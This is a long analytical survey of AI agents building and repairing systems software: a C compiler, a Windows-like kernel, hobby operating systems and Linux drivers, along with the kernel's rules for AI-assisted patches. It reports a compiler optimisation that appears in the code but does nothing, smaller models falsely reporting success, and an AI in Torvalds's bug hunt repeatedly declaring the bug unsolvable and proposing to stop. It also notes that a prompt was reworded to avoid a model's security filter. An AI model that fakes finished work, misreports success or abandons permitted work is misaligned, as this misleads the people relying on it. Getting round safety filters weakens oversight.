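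Regehr gave each shortened program to another company's agent, OpenAI's Codex running gpt-5.3-codex, and asked it to fix CCC. After 11 fixes, he ran each tool overnight, testing about 200,000 programs with each, and found no more wrong results. He discarded one attempted fix because the test program was itself invalid. He didn't study the fixes he kept, so the evidence for them is the test results.

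The 11 bugs were basic. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard closely, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. But in the part of C that these two tools cover, CCC was not so specialised for Carlini's tests that it needed more than a short list of repairs.

### What the code reviewers found

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and its C compiler Clang, calls CCC a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he thinks that several design choices are meant to pass tests, and that the compiler won't generalise well beyond them.

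Lattner calls the code generator a "toy" and says the optimiser rereads assembly text when it should use a more suitable internal form. The parser, which works out the structure of the source code, appears to recover badly from errors. He considers the most serious problem to be that CCC seems not to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions and types. Instead, the parts it needs for its tests seem to be written into the compiler.

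That last claim is at least partly wrong. *CCC vs GCC* quotes an early bug report in which CCC couldn't compile the five-line "hello world" program from its own instructions. The error message shows that CCC had opened the system header `stdio.h` but couldn't find another header, `stddef.h`, at line 34. A compiler that ignored system headers would not have had this problem.

However, CCC's parser starts with a hard-coded list of type names, such as `pid_t`, that normally come from headers, according to the GitHub user kaby76, who added a description of CCC's version of C to a copy of the repository. C compilers have to know which names are types because the line `a * b;` declares a pointer called `b` if `a` is a type, and otherwise multiplies two numbers. The built-in list helps with the Linux kernel, but it could let CCC accept a program that doesn't include the right header, or misread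 one that uses a listed name for something else.

In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Jones tested CCC on obscure features of C, using examples from his book about the language standard. He reports that it handled complex numbers, difficult scoping rules and oddities of the preprocessor. It therefore covers much more of C than a few test programs would need. Its main weakness was failing to reject incorrect code, such as arithmetic on whole data structures or two variables with the same name in the same scope.

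Jones blames the training data, since most published C code compiles and so contains few such errors. Carlini's goals may be just as important. Building the kernel or SQLite requires a compiler to accept correct code, so an agent can succeed at both without writing the checks that reject incorrect code. Programmers rely on those checks to catch their mistakes.

#### An optimisation that does nothing

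CCC contains code for common subexpression elimination, an optimisation that calculates a repeated expression once and reuses the result. For example, if a program calculates `a*b + 1` and then `a*b + 2`, the compiled code should multiply `a` by `b` only once. Jones also looked at the machine instructions for a few small tests and found that CCC had not applied the optimisation.

This is close to a stub. The compiled program still gives the right answer, so an ordinary test passes, and a reviewer who searches the source for the optimisation will find it. Somebody has to compile a program with a repeated calculation and inspect the compiled code to discover the fault. Jones thinks getting an agent to notice the fault may take more skill than getting it to write the optimisation.

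Anthropic's own description of the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists similar gaps. CCC accepts all of GCC's usual optimisation settings but does the same thing for each. It also silently ignores many unrecognised options, so a programmer who asks for an unsupported safety feature may unknowingly get a program without it.

A more dangerous gap is that CCC accepts `_Atomic`, a C keyword for data that several processors may change at once, but treats the data as ordinary. If two processors each add 1 to an ordinary counter that holds 5, both may read 5 and write 6, and one addition is lost. A program with this fault might pass its tests for months. Building Linux would probably not reveal the gap, because the kernel has its own functions for such operations.

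#### How original the compiler is

Carlini called the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner disagrees, writing that GCC and LLVM were clearly in the training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself. Jones searched the web for some of CCC's comments and found no matches, but a translation into Rust would not have to keep the original comments. The agents could run GCC as a reference to check their results, and the model had probably learned from GCC's source code as well.

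### The assembler, the linker and later models

Carlini had written that CCC lacked its own assembler and linker, but within days, by 8 February, *CCC vs GCC* described both as part of the project. Anthropic's description of the repository now says CCC uses them by default. It lists SQLite, Redis and PostgreSQL among the programs that build this way and pass their own test suites, including all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests. It also says CCC can build the kernel, but does not list the kernel among the programs built without outside tools.

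If the list is accurate, it is strong evidence that CCC works on more than its original tests. PostgreSQL's developers wrote those 237 tests to check a database, and a badly compiled database would probably fail some of them. But Claude wrote the description, apart from one paragraph by a human, who warns that the documents "may be wrong and make claims that are false". The same document calls CCC a drop-in replacement for GCC, while Carlini wrote that it was not one yet. The test suites are public, so anyone can repeat the runs.

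Carlini has used this task to compare models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could build the Linux kernel. Because progress has been so fast, the faults seen in February 2026 are a poor guide to what a model could do by the end of the year. Regehr's repairs had already removed some of them by early March.

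A later blog post, Massively Parallel Procrastination's *I vibe-coded a C compiler that can build SQLite*, suggests how casual such a project had become. Its author was getting ready for bed and wanted a job to try out a new agent system, so typed a one-sentence request for a C compiler into a phone, answered a couple of questions and told the agent to work alone. The compiler is for Macs with ARM processors, and the author describes it as much less ambitious than Anthropic's, which targeted several kinds of processor and the Linux kernel. Running query 18 on the SQLite it builds would quickly show whether it avoids CCC's worst result.

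## A Windows-like kernel booted in 38 minutes

In June 2026, Matt Suiche, a security researcher, asked for a rewrite of `ntoskrnl`, the Windows kernel, and Claude Fable 5 wrote a small kernel in Rust. According to Suiche (2026), in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, the model took the project, ntoskrnl-rs, from an empty folder to about 5,100 lines of code in 38 minutes of active work. The kernel booted in the QEMU emulator and passed 14 self-tests. At first it passed only its own tests, whereas the C compiler written by another Claude model had to pass test suites written by other people.

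An AI model narrates the post and calls Suiche "my human", so most of the praise in it is a model's opinion of work done by a model. The post ends with a recruitment pitch for Tolmo, a company that builds fleets of AI agents for security work, so Suiche has a commercial interest in the result. But it also includes detailed counts from the session's log, and several of them weaken the claim in its headline.

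Fable began with a list of seven tasks, ordered so that each part came after the parts it needed. The folder was empty at 13:35. By 13:51 Fable had a scheduler, which decides which thread runs next. It first booted the kernel at 14:10, all the tests had passed by 14:11, and Fable finished at 14:13. Suiche stayed away from the keyboard for about three and a half hours.

### Three of the fourteen tests

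The tests run inside the kernel as it starts, and each prints a line to the log. Going by those lines, three of them work roughly like this:

- **Sleeping.** A thread asks to sleep for a certain time, and the test checks that at least that much time has passed when it wakes. This needs a working timer and scheduler. But a thread that asked for 20 milliseconds and slept for a whole second would also pass.
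- **Waking one thread.** Several threads wait for a signal called a synchronization event. Each time the kernel sets the event, exactly one of them should wake, like people going through a turnstile.
- **Writing to nothing.** Windows has a null device that throws away whatever a program sends it. The test sends some bytes and checks that the device reports accepting them all. A function that returned the number of bytes without contacting any device would pass too.

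The model wrote both the kernel and these tests, but not QEMU. If the kernel had set up the processor's memory tables wrongly, QEMU's emulated processor would probably have crashed before the first test. So the 14 passes are decent evidence for the second of the four levels of claim, that memory, the timer and the scheduler worked on the main path.

The tests are much weaker evidence that the kernel behaves like Windows. For example, Windows also has a notification event, which stays set and wakes every waiting thread. If the model had confused the two kinds, the test would have contained the same mistake and passed. A better check would make the same calls on a real copy of Windows and compare the results. Windows is easy to obtain, so this could have been done from the start.

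### A bug that would have stopped the timer

The best evidence of the model's competence is a bug it fixed at 13:57, before the kernel had booted. The bug involved the local interrupt controller, the part of each processor that delivers interrupts. After delivering an interrupt, the controller holds back others of the same or lower priority until the kernel sends an "end of interrupt" signal.

A kernel uses regular timer interrupts to share the processor between threads. If it sends the signal too late, this can happen:

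1. Thread A is running when the timer interrupts it.
2. The handler decides that A has had its turn and switches to thread B.
3. The instruction that sends "end of interrupt" comes after the switch, so it will run only when A runs again.
4. The controller is still waiting for the signal and delivers no more timer interrupts.
5. Without them, the kernel can't take the processor away from B. If B never gives it up, A never runs and never sends the signal.

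Fable moved the signal ahead of the switch to fix a mistake it had just made, one familiar to people who write small kernels. The code looks almost the same in either order, and each line is correct by itself, so finding the mistake requires understanding how the controller and the scheduler interact. If the bug had survived until the first boot, the sleep test would probably have hung without any useful message.

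The second bug the model caught was less significant than Suiche's follow-up suggests. Windows gives each processor an interrupt request level, a number that determines which interrupts it currently accepts. Fable had also written 12 tests that run as an ordinary program and use threads to simulate processors. One test failed because all the threads shared a single level. Fable gave each thread its own, and all 12 tests passed. According to the first post, the fault was in the simulated processor used for testing. On a PC, the hardware already gives each processor its own level.

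In a 13-minute session that evening, Fable traced a more obscure problem. The test script had started QEMU in the background, and when QEMU tried to change the terminal's settings, the host operating system suspended it, so a working kernel appeared to have hung. An agent that trusted the script's result might have started rewriting correct code.

### How many boots fit into 38 minutes

Many readers doubted the 38-minute figure. *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, by Suiche, quotes Maxime Chevalier, who asked whether the model could even produce enough text in that time and "how many times can you even compile and boot said kernel".

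Fable produced about 407,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models write), or between 130 and 180 a second. The post describes almost all of this as code, which can't be right, because that would be 80 tokens for each line of the kernel and a line of Rust seldom takes more than 20. Much of the rest was probably reasoning that Anthropic doesn't show to users, since the log contains 59 empty thinking blocks. The model may have done a lot of its debugging in that reasoning.

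Each boot took about eight seconds, and Fable needed very few. It tested what it could in the ordinary program and left QEMU until the end, where the kernel passed the first time. The log supports this, since Fable ran only 25 shell commands across both sessions, including all the building, testing and booting. The post's claim of a single boot is slightly too strong, because Fable also reported that both the debug and release builds passed. There is no figure to answer Chevalier's question about compiling.

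The two posts also differ on how the timer bug was found. In the first, Fable notices it in the code that handles interrupts, while in the second, one of the fast tests catches it. The first account seems more likely, because the tests simulated the interrupt levels and the scheduler, but neither post mentions simulating the interrupt controller, where the bug would have appeared.

Passing on the first boot is impressive, but it also means the kernel had very few chances to fail. A timing fault might appear only once in a thousand boots. At eight seconds per boot, a simple loop could have booted the kernel about 1,500 times while Suiche was away. The second post concedes that the model wrote its own tests, and that nobody had tested the kernel with random inputs or with the specialised tools for detecting timing faults and undefined behaviour.

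### Eight days of debugging

The kernel that booted at 14:10 could not run a program. It had no way to load one from a file and no user mode, the restricted processor mode in which ordinary applications run. Its threads ran only the self-tests. The first post states these limits and calls the result "nano-minimal".

Suiche spent about the next eight days extending the kernel with another model, Claude Opus 4.8. To run even a small Windows program such as `sort.exe`, the kernel has to read the file, put each part at the right address, and find every library function the program needs. It must then create a process, switch to user mode, handle the program's requests, and clean up when it exits. A mistake in any of these steps can cause a crash.

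| | Up to the first boot and test fixes (Fable 5) | Afterwards (Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 + 13 minutes of active work | about 8 days |
| Turns | 197 | 7,491 |
| Code in new files | about 5,200 lines | about 7,400 lines |
| New files written | 45 | 91 |
| Edits to existing code | 18 | about 1,290 |
| What ran | 14 self-tests | Windows drivers, three small Microsoft programs and part of a fourth |

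A turn here is one step in the log, such as a message, a command or a block of reasoning. The times are not directly comparable because the eight days include nights and breaks, so the number of edits is a better guide. Fable made fewer than one edit for every two files it wrote, while Opus made about 14 for every new file. About 40% of the new code was in place after 3% of the turns, and most of the work after that was editing.

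By the end, `sort.exe`, `choice.exe` and `where.exe` ran to completion. The Windows command prompt, `cmd.exe`, could load, run its command loop and exit, but it could not yet execute arbitrary commands. An estimate of the remaining time based on the first boot would have been too low by a factor of hundreds, even without counting the work still needed to make the command prompt usable.

The two phases can't show which model is better. Fable had the easier work of writing new code, when there was nothing yet to break. Suiche chose Opus for the rest because Fable's filters block some cybersecurity work. When he switched to Fable, he had removed the word "secure" from the project's instructions, though Fable had not refused anything. He probably couldn't have used Fable for most of the eight days anyway, because a US export-control directive made Anthropic suspend it two days after its release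 on 10 June.

#### What "unmodified" means here

Microsoft's own programs are a better test than anything the model wrote, because they contain assumptions about Windows that the model didn't choose. The project ran these files unmodified, but it supplied its own partial replacements for the shared libraries, such as `kernel32`, through which Windows programs make most of their requests. A program could therefore run correctly until it needed a function that the project hadn't written yet.

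The drivers are harder to judge. According to the first post, the kernel loaded driver files built with Microsoft's tools, and those drivers used the kernel's timers, events and input/output requests. The project's public page, Suiche's *nanokrnl*, names only one of them, `null.sys`, the driver for the null device. Neither June post mentions a driver for a physical device such as a network card, so there is no evidence that the kernel could handle the registers, DMA and power management that make real drivers difficult.

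### What worked by July

The project soon had a new name, nanokrnl, and a web page where anyone could try it. By 3 July, visitors could type commands such as `dir`, `whoami` and `where cmd.exe` into Microsoft's real command prompt, according to *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab* (Suiche, 2026). The limit on `cmd.exe` reported on 22 June was therefore mostly gone within two weeks.

The common command `dir | sort` still failed. It should list the files in a folder and pass the list to `sort.exe` through a pipe, a channel between two programs. The pipe existed, but `dir` sent its output to the screen instead. The kernel also used one table for the whole system to store handles, the numbers that programs use to refer to open files and pipes, while Windows keeps a separate table for each process. With a shared table, a program that opened the screen could get the number another program was using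 for its pipe. Fixing that is a lot of work because it means changing how every process holds its files.

The kernel also relied on stubs. When a program needed a missing library function, nanokrnl connected it to a stub that returned zero and logged the function's name, which gave the agent a useful list of functions to implement. But zero means different things in different functions. The published log lists two missing functions. Zero from `GetFileInformationByHandleEx` means failure, which a careful program can handle, but zero from `_pipe` means success, so the program would carry on with a pipe that did not exist. The project has since replaced the `_pipe` stub.

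#### Checks from outside the project

*A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I*, from a later series bylined Twinkle, reports that the kernel had 67 self-tests by July. That is nearly five times the earlier number, but outside checks found faults of a kind that more self-tests could easily have missed.

The web page runs the kernel in nanox, a small emulator written for the project. Its makers compared it with Unicorn, which uses QEMU's processor code, and found that nanox lacked BSWAP, a standard instruction that reverses byte order. Starting the kernel takes about 100 million instructions, and none of them was a BSWAP until the project added file sharing.

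WinDbg, Microsoft's kernel debugger, was a stricter test of how closely the kernel resembled Windows. It reads a crashed kernel's memory and needs particular values to be at exact positions. Suiche (2026), in *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part III*, describes how WinDbg rejected nanokrnl's process records because they began with the process's ID number, where Windows stores a code for the type of object. After the project moved the number, WinDbg accepted the record.

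However, the kernel fills in these records just before it writes the crash file, so that the debugger can read them. WinDbg's ability to read the file shows that the format is right, but it is not evidence that the kernel schedules threads or manages memory as Windows does. According to the same post, the kernel had never run on real hardware.

### Foundation or demo

Fable wrote a small kernel that copied the names, the division into parts and some of the data layouts of the Windows design, which is known as NT. Microsoft's kernel has millions of lines of code. The first post's title calls Fable's kernel "a Windows kernel", but the second post says, "It is not Windows." Both posts also describe it as "NT-shaped", which is fair.

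The first post also calls the 38-minute kernel "a real foundation, not a demo". It was a demo, but there is some evidence that it was also a foundation. When Fable set up the processor's table of memory segments, it used Windows's order and explained in a comment that this would make system calls easier to add later. Opus then added them. It is hard to know how much of Fable's code survived 1,290 edits, but the code is public, so someone could compare the versions.

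The claim that the model was solving a problem "with no prior solutions to copy" is less convincing. ReactOS, an open-source project, has been rebuilding the same Windows design since the 1990s, and popular tutorials explain how to write a small kernel in Rust. One of them uses the same exit code, 33, to signal that every test has passed. This doesn't mean that Fable copied code, but it had probably learned from many small kernels that get as far as booting and from far fewer that run Microsoft's programs.

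### VibeOS and later systems

By January 2026, Kaan Şenol, a student in Turin, had already built an operating system, VibeOS, that went further in some ways. It also starts on real hardware, a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, and has a graphical interface, a C compiler, Python, a simple web browser and the game Doom. Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* (2026) reports that he built it in 64 sessions with Claude, wrote none of the code himself and knew little about systems programming.

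Models improved quickly. In *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*, Şenol recalls that earlier models could not even write "hello" to the screen. He tried again when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and had Claude reread its previous work at the start of every session, which he believes kept it from slipping into "demo mode".

VibeOS is less complete than its list of applications suggests. It has no memory protection, so any program can overwrite another program or the kernel itself. Modern websites often crash the whole system, whereas a browser fault on an ordinary computer usually closes only the browser. Networking works only in the emulator. The Raspberry Pi Zero 2W has Wi-Fi but no Ethernet socket, so getting VibeOS online there would probably require a Wi-Fi driver much like the one Varankin's agents wrote for FreeBSD.

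By autumn, agents were building much larger systems. Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, directed GPT-5.6 Sol for 11 days to produce Ginux, a kernel that runs unmodified Linux programs. According to TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026), it has about 139,000 lines, including tests, and can start Rocky Linux 10. Of the 375 system calls in the version of Linux it imitates, 82 work fully, 245 work partly and 48 are deliberately blocked. Ginux runs only in QEMU. Running real Linux distributions on it exposed bugs that the project's own tests had missed.

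Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then removed that limit. In November, Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reported that the model had directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts on a laptop. It has its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage and an installer. The article's evidence is Anthropic's account and a video. These show far more working parts than Suiche's kernel had after eight days, but not how the laptop handles a power cut or a night in sleep mode. Later that month, *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* (Tyson, 2026) covered LiberNT, another AI-written system based on the NT design, built for three processor families.

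## Repairing and updating existing Linux drivers

Suiche's kernel and VibeOS were incomplete. An agent that repairs an old driver starts with code that already handles errors, chip variants and shutdown, so it has much less to invent, but it can break something that used to work. In Linux, an experienced maintainer usually reads such a change before it reaches users. Few of the projects described so far had to pass that check.

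### A tape driver from the 1990s

Dmitry Brant recovers data from old tape cartridges as a hobby. Many are QIC-80 tapes, which homes and small businesses used for backups in the 1990s. QIC-80 drives plug into a PC's floppy disk controller, which has no built-in support for tapes, so the driver has to use the controller in a way it wasn't designed for to send the drive the right commands. Linux's driver for these drives, ftape, lost support in about 2000 and was soon removed from the kernel. Brant kept an old PC with a very old version of Linux just to run it.

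In 2025 Brant asked Claude Code to modernise the driver. According to *Using Claude Code to modernize a 25-year-old kernel driver*, he explained in a few sentences what the driver did, said that it compiled only under kernel 2.4, and asked for a version that would build with the latest kernels.

The agent did the first part almost alone. It compiled the driver, read the errors, replaced functions and structures that the kernel no longer had, and tried again until the code compiled for kernel 6.8. Brant corrected a few places by hand. He then asked whether he could build the driver without a full copy of the kernel source, and the agent wrote the build files for that.

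Compiler errors usually identify functions that have been removed, but they reveal little about what those functions did. For example, Linux 2.4 had a function, `cli()`, that could block interrupts on every processor. The nearest modern replacement affects only the processor that calls it. If an agent replaces `cli()` with it, the driver compiles, but an interrupt on another processor can change data that the old code protected. Brant doesn't say how the agent dealt with locking.

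The new module loaded but could not communicate with the tape drive. Loading a kernel module requires administrator rights, and Brant didn't want the agent to do that by itself, so he loaded the module and pasted the kernel's log messages into the conversation as feedback. He also had a log from a successful tape read on the old system, and the agent compared the two logs. Schaller's scanner project later used recordings of USB traffic in much the same way.

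After a few rounds, the agent found that the floppy controller's address had not been set. It defaulted to −1, which is FFFF in 16-bit hexadecimal, and the driver treated FFFF as a sign that there was no controller. Moving the driver out of the kernel source may have caused this, since a full kernel build can supply such values from its own configuration. With the addresses set, the module detected the drive and copied the contents of a test tape.

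The job took two evenings. Brant thinks he could have done it alone, but only after several weeks of reading about kernel programming as it was 25 years ago. He had plenty of experience with C and a little with kernel modules, and he thinks the job would have been impossible without some knowledge of how modules work. He doesn't name the model version, so this judgement applies to the agents of 2025.

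He checked the driver on the floppy-port tape drives in his collection and on parallel-port drives, so it was tested on a broader range of real hardware than most of the new drivers were. He could have tested it even better by reading the same cartridge on both the new machine and the old PC, which still had a working copy of ftape, and comparing the two files byte by byte. His account doesn't mention doing this or writing to a tape. Someone who only recovers old data could use the driver for years without noticing if writing was broken.

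### Eighteen boots for a one-line fix

In August 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, had a computer that booted to a black screen. The fault was in Xe, the driver for Intel's newer graphics cards. The program that draws the desktop failed when it first used the card, and failed again after the login manager restarted it.

Torvalds's card has 16 GiB of memory and reserves part of it for information about compressed data. The driver calculates where the reserved area starts and lets programs use everything below that address. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Turns to AI to Track Down Intel Xe GPU Bug*, the driver rounded the address up to the next multiple of 128 KiB when it should have rounded down.

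Suppose the reserved area starts at 1,000 KiB. If the driver rounds up to the next multiple of 128, it makes everything below 1,024 KiB available to programs, including 24 KiB reserved for the card. Rounding down to 896 KiB wastes 104 KiB, a negligible amount on a card of this size. Both methods give the same answer when the area starts at an exact multiple of 128 KiB, which may be why the fault could go unnoticed on other cards.

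A human seems to have made the mistake. Auld (2024), who worked for Intel, added a line to the same function to round the address up in *drm/xe/vram*. Two people reviewed the change and another tested it. He said Intel's specification told software to round up, so a reviewer who checked the line against the specification would probably have approved it. Almost two years passed before someone found that the result was wrong.

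Torvalds needed 18 boots, and 24 patches that added debugging output, to find the problem. The AI wrote debugging code and analysed the results while he directed the search. It also wrote the message explaining the final fix. According to Torvalds's note, quoted in Willison (2026), the AI several times declared the problem "impossible and unsolvable" and suggested writing a report instead. It continued each time he told it to.

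This was memory corruption, the kind of fault that one Hacker News reader had expected to defeat agents because the crash happens far from its cause. The AI helped find the cause, but only with a person who refused to stop. *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* (Prakash, 2026) argues that a user who didn't understand the code would have accepted the AI's verdict. That is likely, but persisting didn't require expertise. A novice could also have typed "keep going", and a working desktop would have been an easy sign of success. But a novice might not have noticed if the AI had made the screen work by hiding the corruption.

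Giving up too early is also less harmful than reporting a false success, as the smaller models did in the radio-tag experiment. Torvalds knew after every boot that the bug was still there.

Prakash thinks Torvalds would have found the bug without AI in slightly more time. Torvalds called the AI's help enormous, but nobody can tell from one bug how many hours it saved. He did not disclose which model or tool he used. The fix was due in Linux 7.3, and he also marked it for older kernels that still receive repairs.

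### Two speedups for the same memory patches

On 10 October 2026, Torvalds published eight experimental patches that Claude Code had written under his direction. They concern the Linux kernel's memory management, which every driver and program depends on.

When a program reads a file, Linux keeps a copy in memory, in what kernel developers call the page cache. Later reads use that copy. Before each read, the kernel adds 1 to a counter to show that someone is using the memory, and it subtracts 1 afterwards. Without the counter, this could happen:

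1. Processor A finds the right piece of memory and is about to copy data from it.
2. Processor B needs memory, removes that piece from the cache and fills it with part of another file.
3. Processor A copies the wrong file's data.

The counter prevents this, but updating it is slow when many processors read the same file, because only one processor can change it at a time and each must first fetch the latest value. For a 16-byte read, updating the counter can take longer than copying the data.

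Torvalds's patches avoid the counter by using read-copy-update (RCU), a method that Linux already uses in many places. The kernel can still remove a piece of memory from the cache at any time, but it doesn't reuse that memory until every read that might have found it has finished. The drawback is that some memory sits idle for a moment (Rudra, 2026, *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*).

Torvalds measured the effect on a laptop with four cores, each of which can run two threads. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives the results for repeated reads of 16 bytes from one cached file:

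| Threads | Before (million reads a second) | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8 | nearly 9 | about 1.1 times |
| 4, on separate cores | 9–12 | 25–26 | 2.1 to 2.9 times |
| 8 | about 10 | 30–33 | 3 to 3.3 times |

With the old code, eight threads together did hardly more work than one. The patches barely help a single thread, but the gain grows as more threads compete.

Other reports gave a much larger number. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* included a 23-fold gain in a synthetic test. That gain can't come from the laptop test, because it would mean 230 million reads a second (23 times 10 million). Eight threads at the single-thread speed of 9 million would reach only 72 million, even if they never slowed each other down.

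A machine with many more cores than the laptop could produce a 23-fold gain. If the old code stayed at about 10 million reads a second regardless of the number of cores, and the new code could do 9 million per core, 26 cores would be enough, and many servers have more. This is an inference from the laptop figures, but it fits the report in Tom's Hardware that the problem arises when many processors read the same file, as they may with databases and web servers.

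Neither number measures how much faster an ordinary computer would feel. According to the French article *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif pour le noyau*, the real effect should be much smaller and mainly on servers. Torvalds had also turned off some of the laptop's security protections, and the patches make some reads slower, particularly when the data is not yet in memory.

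The idea behind the patches was not new either. In 2024, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Matthew Wilcox reported a problem with small random reads and Torvalds wrote a patch in response. Shutsemau (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, proposed another way to speed up short reads. In the discussion that followed, David Hildenbrand said he would prefer to free the memory under RCU, in a message that Torvalds (2025) quoted. The agent therefore had expert direction and an approach that kernel developers had already discussed. It contributed the code, which can still be the hard part.

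Claude Code also wrote the test programs and did the review behind the list of known problems, so neither is an independent check. Torvalds ran the speed measurements himself, but speed measurements don't show whether one read in a billion returns data from the wrong file. In mid-October the patches were still in a separate branch, with no date for adding them to Linux, and their description included a long discussion of the unsolved problems.

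### Small changes and old graphics cards

Sixteen months earlier, kernel developers had expected much less. At a conference in June 2025, Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable Linux versions, said that language models did very well on limited jobs with a clear goal, but that nobody could ask one for a whole new device driver. Corbet (2025) covered the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* and remarked that nobody was yet telling stories about AI-written memory-management algorithms.

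Levin's example was a patch that a model wrote in full and Linux accepted for version 6.15. It replaced one way of making a hash table, a structure for finding data quickly, with a newer one. The old code gave the table's size as 128 entries, while the new interface expected the size as an exponent of two. Copying the number across would have requested 2 to the power of 128 entries. The model correctly changed it to 7, and also removed a step that the new interface made unnecessary.

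Varankin's agents wrote a new driver within nine months of that talk, although only to the standard of a demo. But the kind of task Levin recommended has remained common. Klotz (2026) reported in *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding* that in June 2026 developers used GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, to clean up R600, the driver for AMD's Radeon HD 2000 to HD 6000 graphics cards. The oldest of these cards went on sale in 2007.

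A cleanup is supposed to make code easier to maintain without changing what it does, so the developer has a simple check: the old and new versions should draw the same picture. But R600 covers five numbered series of cards, so someone would have to run the same graphics tests before and after the cleanup on at least one card from each series. Otherwise, the first report of a fault may come from an owner months later.

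### The load on maintainers

A contributor can now produce a patch in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out whether it is correct. In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of Linux's most senior maintainers, who posts as gregkh (2026), announced that he no longer accepts AI-generated or AI-assisted patches to staging, except for security fixes that the contributor has proved on the actual hardware. Staging is the part of Linux that holds drivers not yet up to the kernel's normal standard, and newcomers often practise on them.

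He also wrote that AI had become very good at finding suspected security problems in kernel code, but that "at least 1/3 of the results" from even the best tools were wrong or harmful. This is an experienced maintainer's estimate for reported findings, not for accepted AI-written patches.

If the estimate is right, up to two thirds of the findings are useful, which is remarkable for an automatic tool. Sorting them is still a heavy burden. If 10 of 30 reports are bad, the maintainer must study all 30. The bad ones may take longer, because ruling out a bug usually means checking every path through the code, while one crash is enough to confirm a real bug.

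Torvalds has become much more positive about AI. In 2024 he called the AI industry 90% marketing, but by July 2026 he was telling critics that Linux was not an anti-AI project. Rudra reports that in Prague in October, Torvalds said he really liked using AI and that it was improving the kernel, but that the load on maintainers had become a real problem.

A month later Torvalds was more optimistic about that too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, published on 10 November, BPF had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. BPF is the part of the kernel that lets it safely run small programs inside itself, for tasks such as filtering network packets. Torvalds thinks the surge of AI bug reports may be settling down.

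That would help, because a report with a good fix leaves the maintainer less to do. But BPF is a favourable case because it is mostly software, so an agent can test a fix in a virtual machine. Testing a driver fix may require a card that the contributor doesn't have. We also can't tell much about how many fixes were right from an increase in their number.

AI can also reduce maintainers' workload. Levin described a tool called AUTOSEL, which helps decide which changes to copy into older kernels. Maintainers must consider about 100 changes every day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable. Several models vote on each change, and if enough of them agree, a person looks at it.

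In 2025, Levin considered it too expensive to have AI check every new patch before Linux accepted it. According to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), by October 2026 the kernel had a review bot, Sashiko, and Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain Linux's networking code, had secured a budget for reviews with Meta's language models. He runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented faults. This should remove many false alarms, but the models can't check what a patch does to a real graphics card.

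### Linux's rules for AI-assisted code

Linux accepts AI-assisted code if the person who signs off on it reviews all the generated code and takes full responsibility for it. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page, as of August 2026, forbids AI agents from adding this line.

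This is how Linux deals with the doubt about ownership that led OpenBSD to refuse de Grivel's file system, but it doesn't settle that doubt. One reader of Corbet's 2025 article argued that the signature is invalid because none of the options in the certificate fits code from a language model. Levin had said at the conference that he hadn't really thought about the licensing question and assumed he was free to use what a model produced.

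The page is more detailed about bugs that an AI finds. For these, the agent must:

1. try to write a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the bug on demand, unless the bug is trivial, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real
2. write a fix, which is compulsory because, with rare exceptions, an AI that can find a bug can also fix it
3. build the fix, check that it works and discard it if it doesn't
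4. describe the problem and the solution
5. say openly if it could not build or test the fix, or could not produce a reproducer
6. leave the sending to a person.

The fifth rule addresses a main complaint in this area. According to the page, maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. An untested driver fix can look exactly like a tested one. If an agent writes "I had no card to test this on", the maintainer can decide whether to find someone who has one.

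The third rule has a gap because it lets the agent check its fix by repeating a complete analysis of the code instead of running the reproducer. An agent that misunderstands a device can therefore reread its own fix and approve it without running anything. The page also advises writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its reasoning available. That saves work, but it carries any mistake in the reasoning into the fix. Kroah-Hartman's rule for staging is much stricter because it requires a test on the hardware.

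Until October 2026, the rules also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line when they had used AI. The August version asked them to list only the general label "LLM", not the model's name, and any special analysis tools. On 15 October, Posch reported that the maintainers were dropping the requirement. Some people objected, but key maintainers had already agreed, and Posch expected the change to go ahead. Contributors who use an agent would still have to sign for the code.

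Readers of Corbet's article had already argued about disclosure in 2025, when they noticed that Levin's patch for 6.15 didn't mention the model. One said that nobody declares which editor they used and that only the quality of the patch matters. Another replied that reviewers learn to look for mistakes that honest people make. A model may write a tidy, well-documented patch that calls a nonexistent function, which a person is unlikely to do. If the patch were labeled, the reviewer would know to look for such errors.

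That second argument is probably weaker now that agents compile their code, since a call to a missing function fails at once. The label is still worth keeping as a record. If it were applied consistently, someone could count how many AI-assisted driver fixes later needed another fix, and compare that with ordinary ones. Kroah-Hartman says it is very obvious when a beginner has used a language model. It is probably much less obvious when an expert has directed the agent and edited the result, so a count based on guessing which patches used AI would miss many of the better ones.

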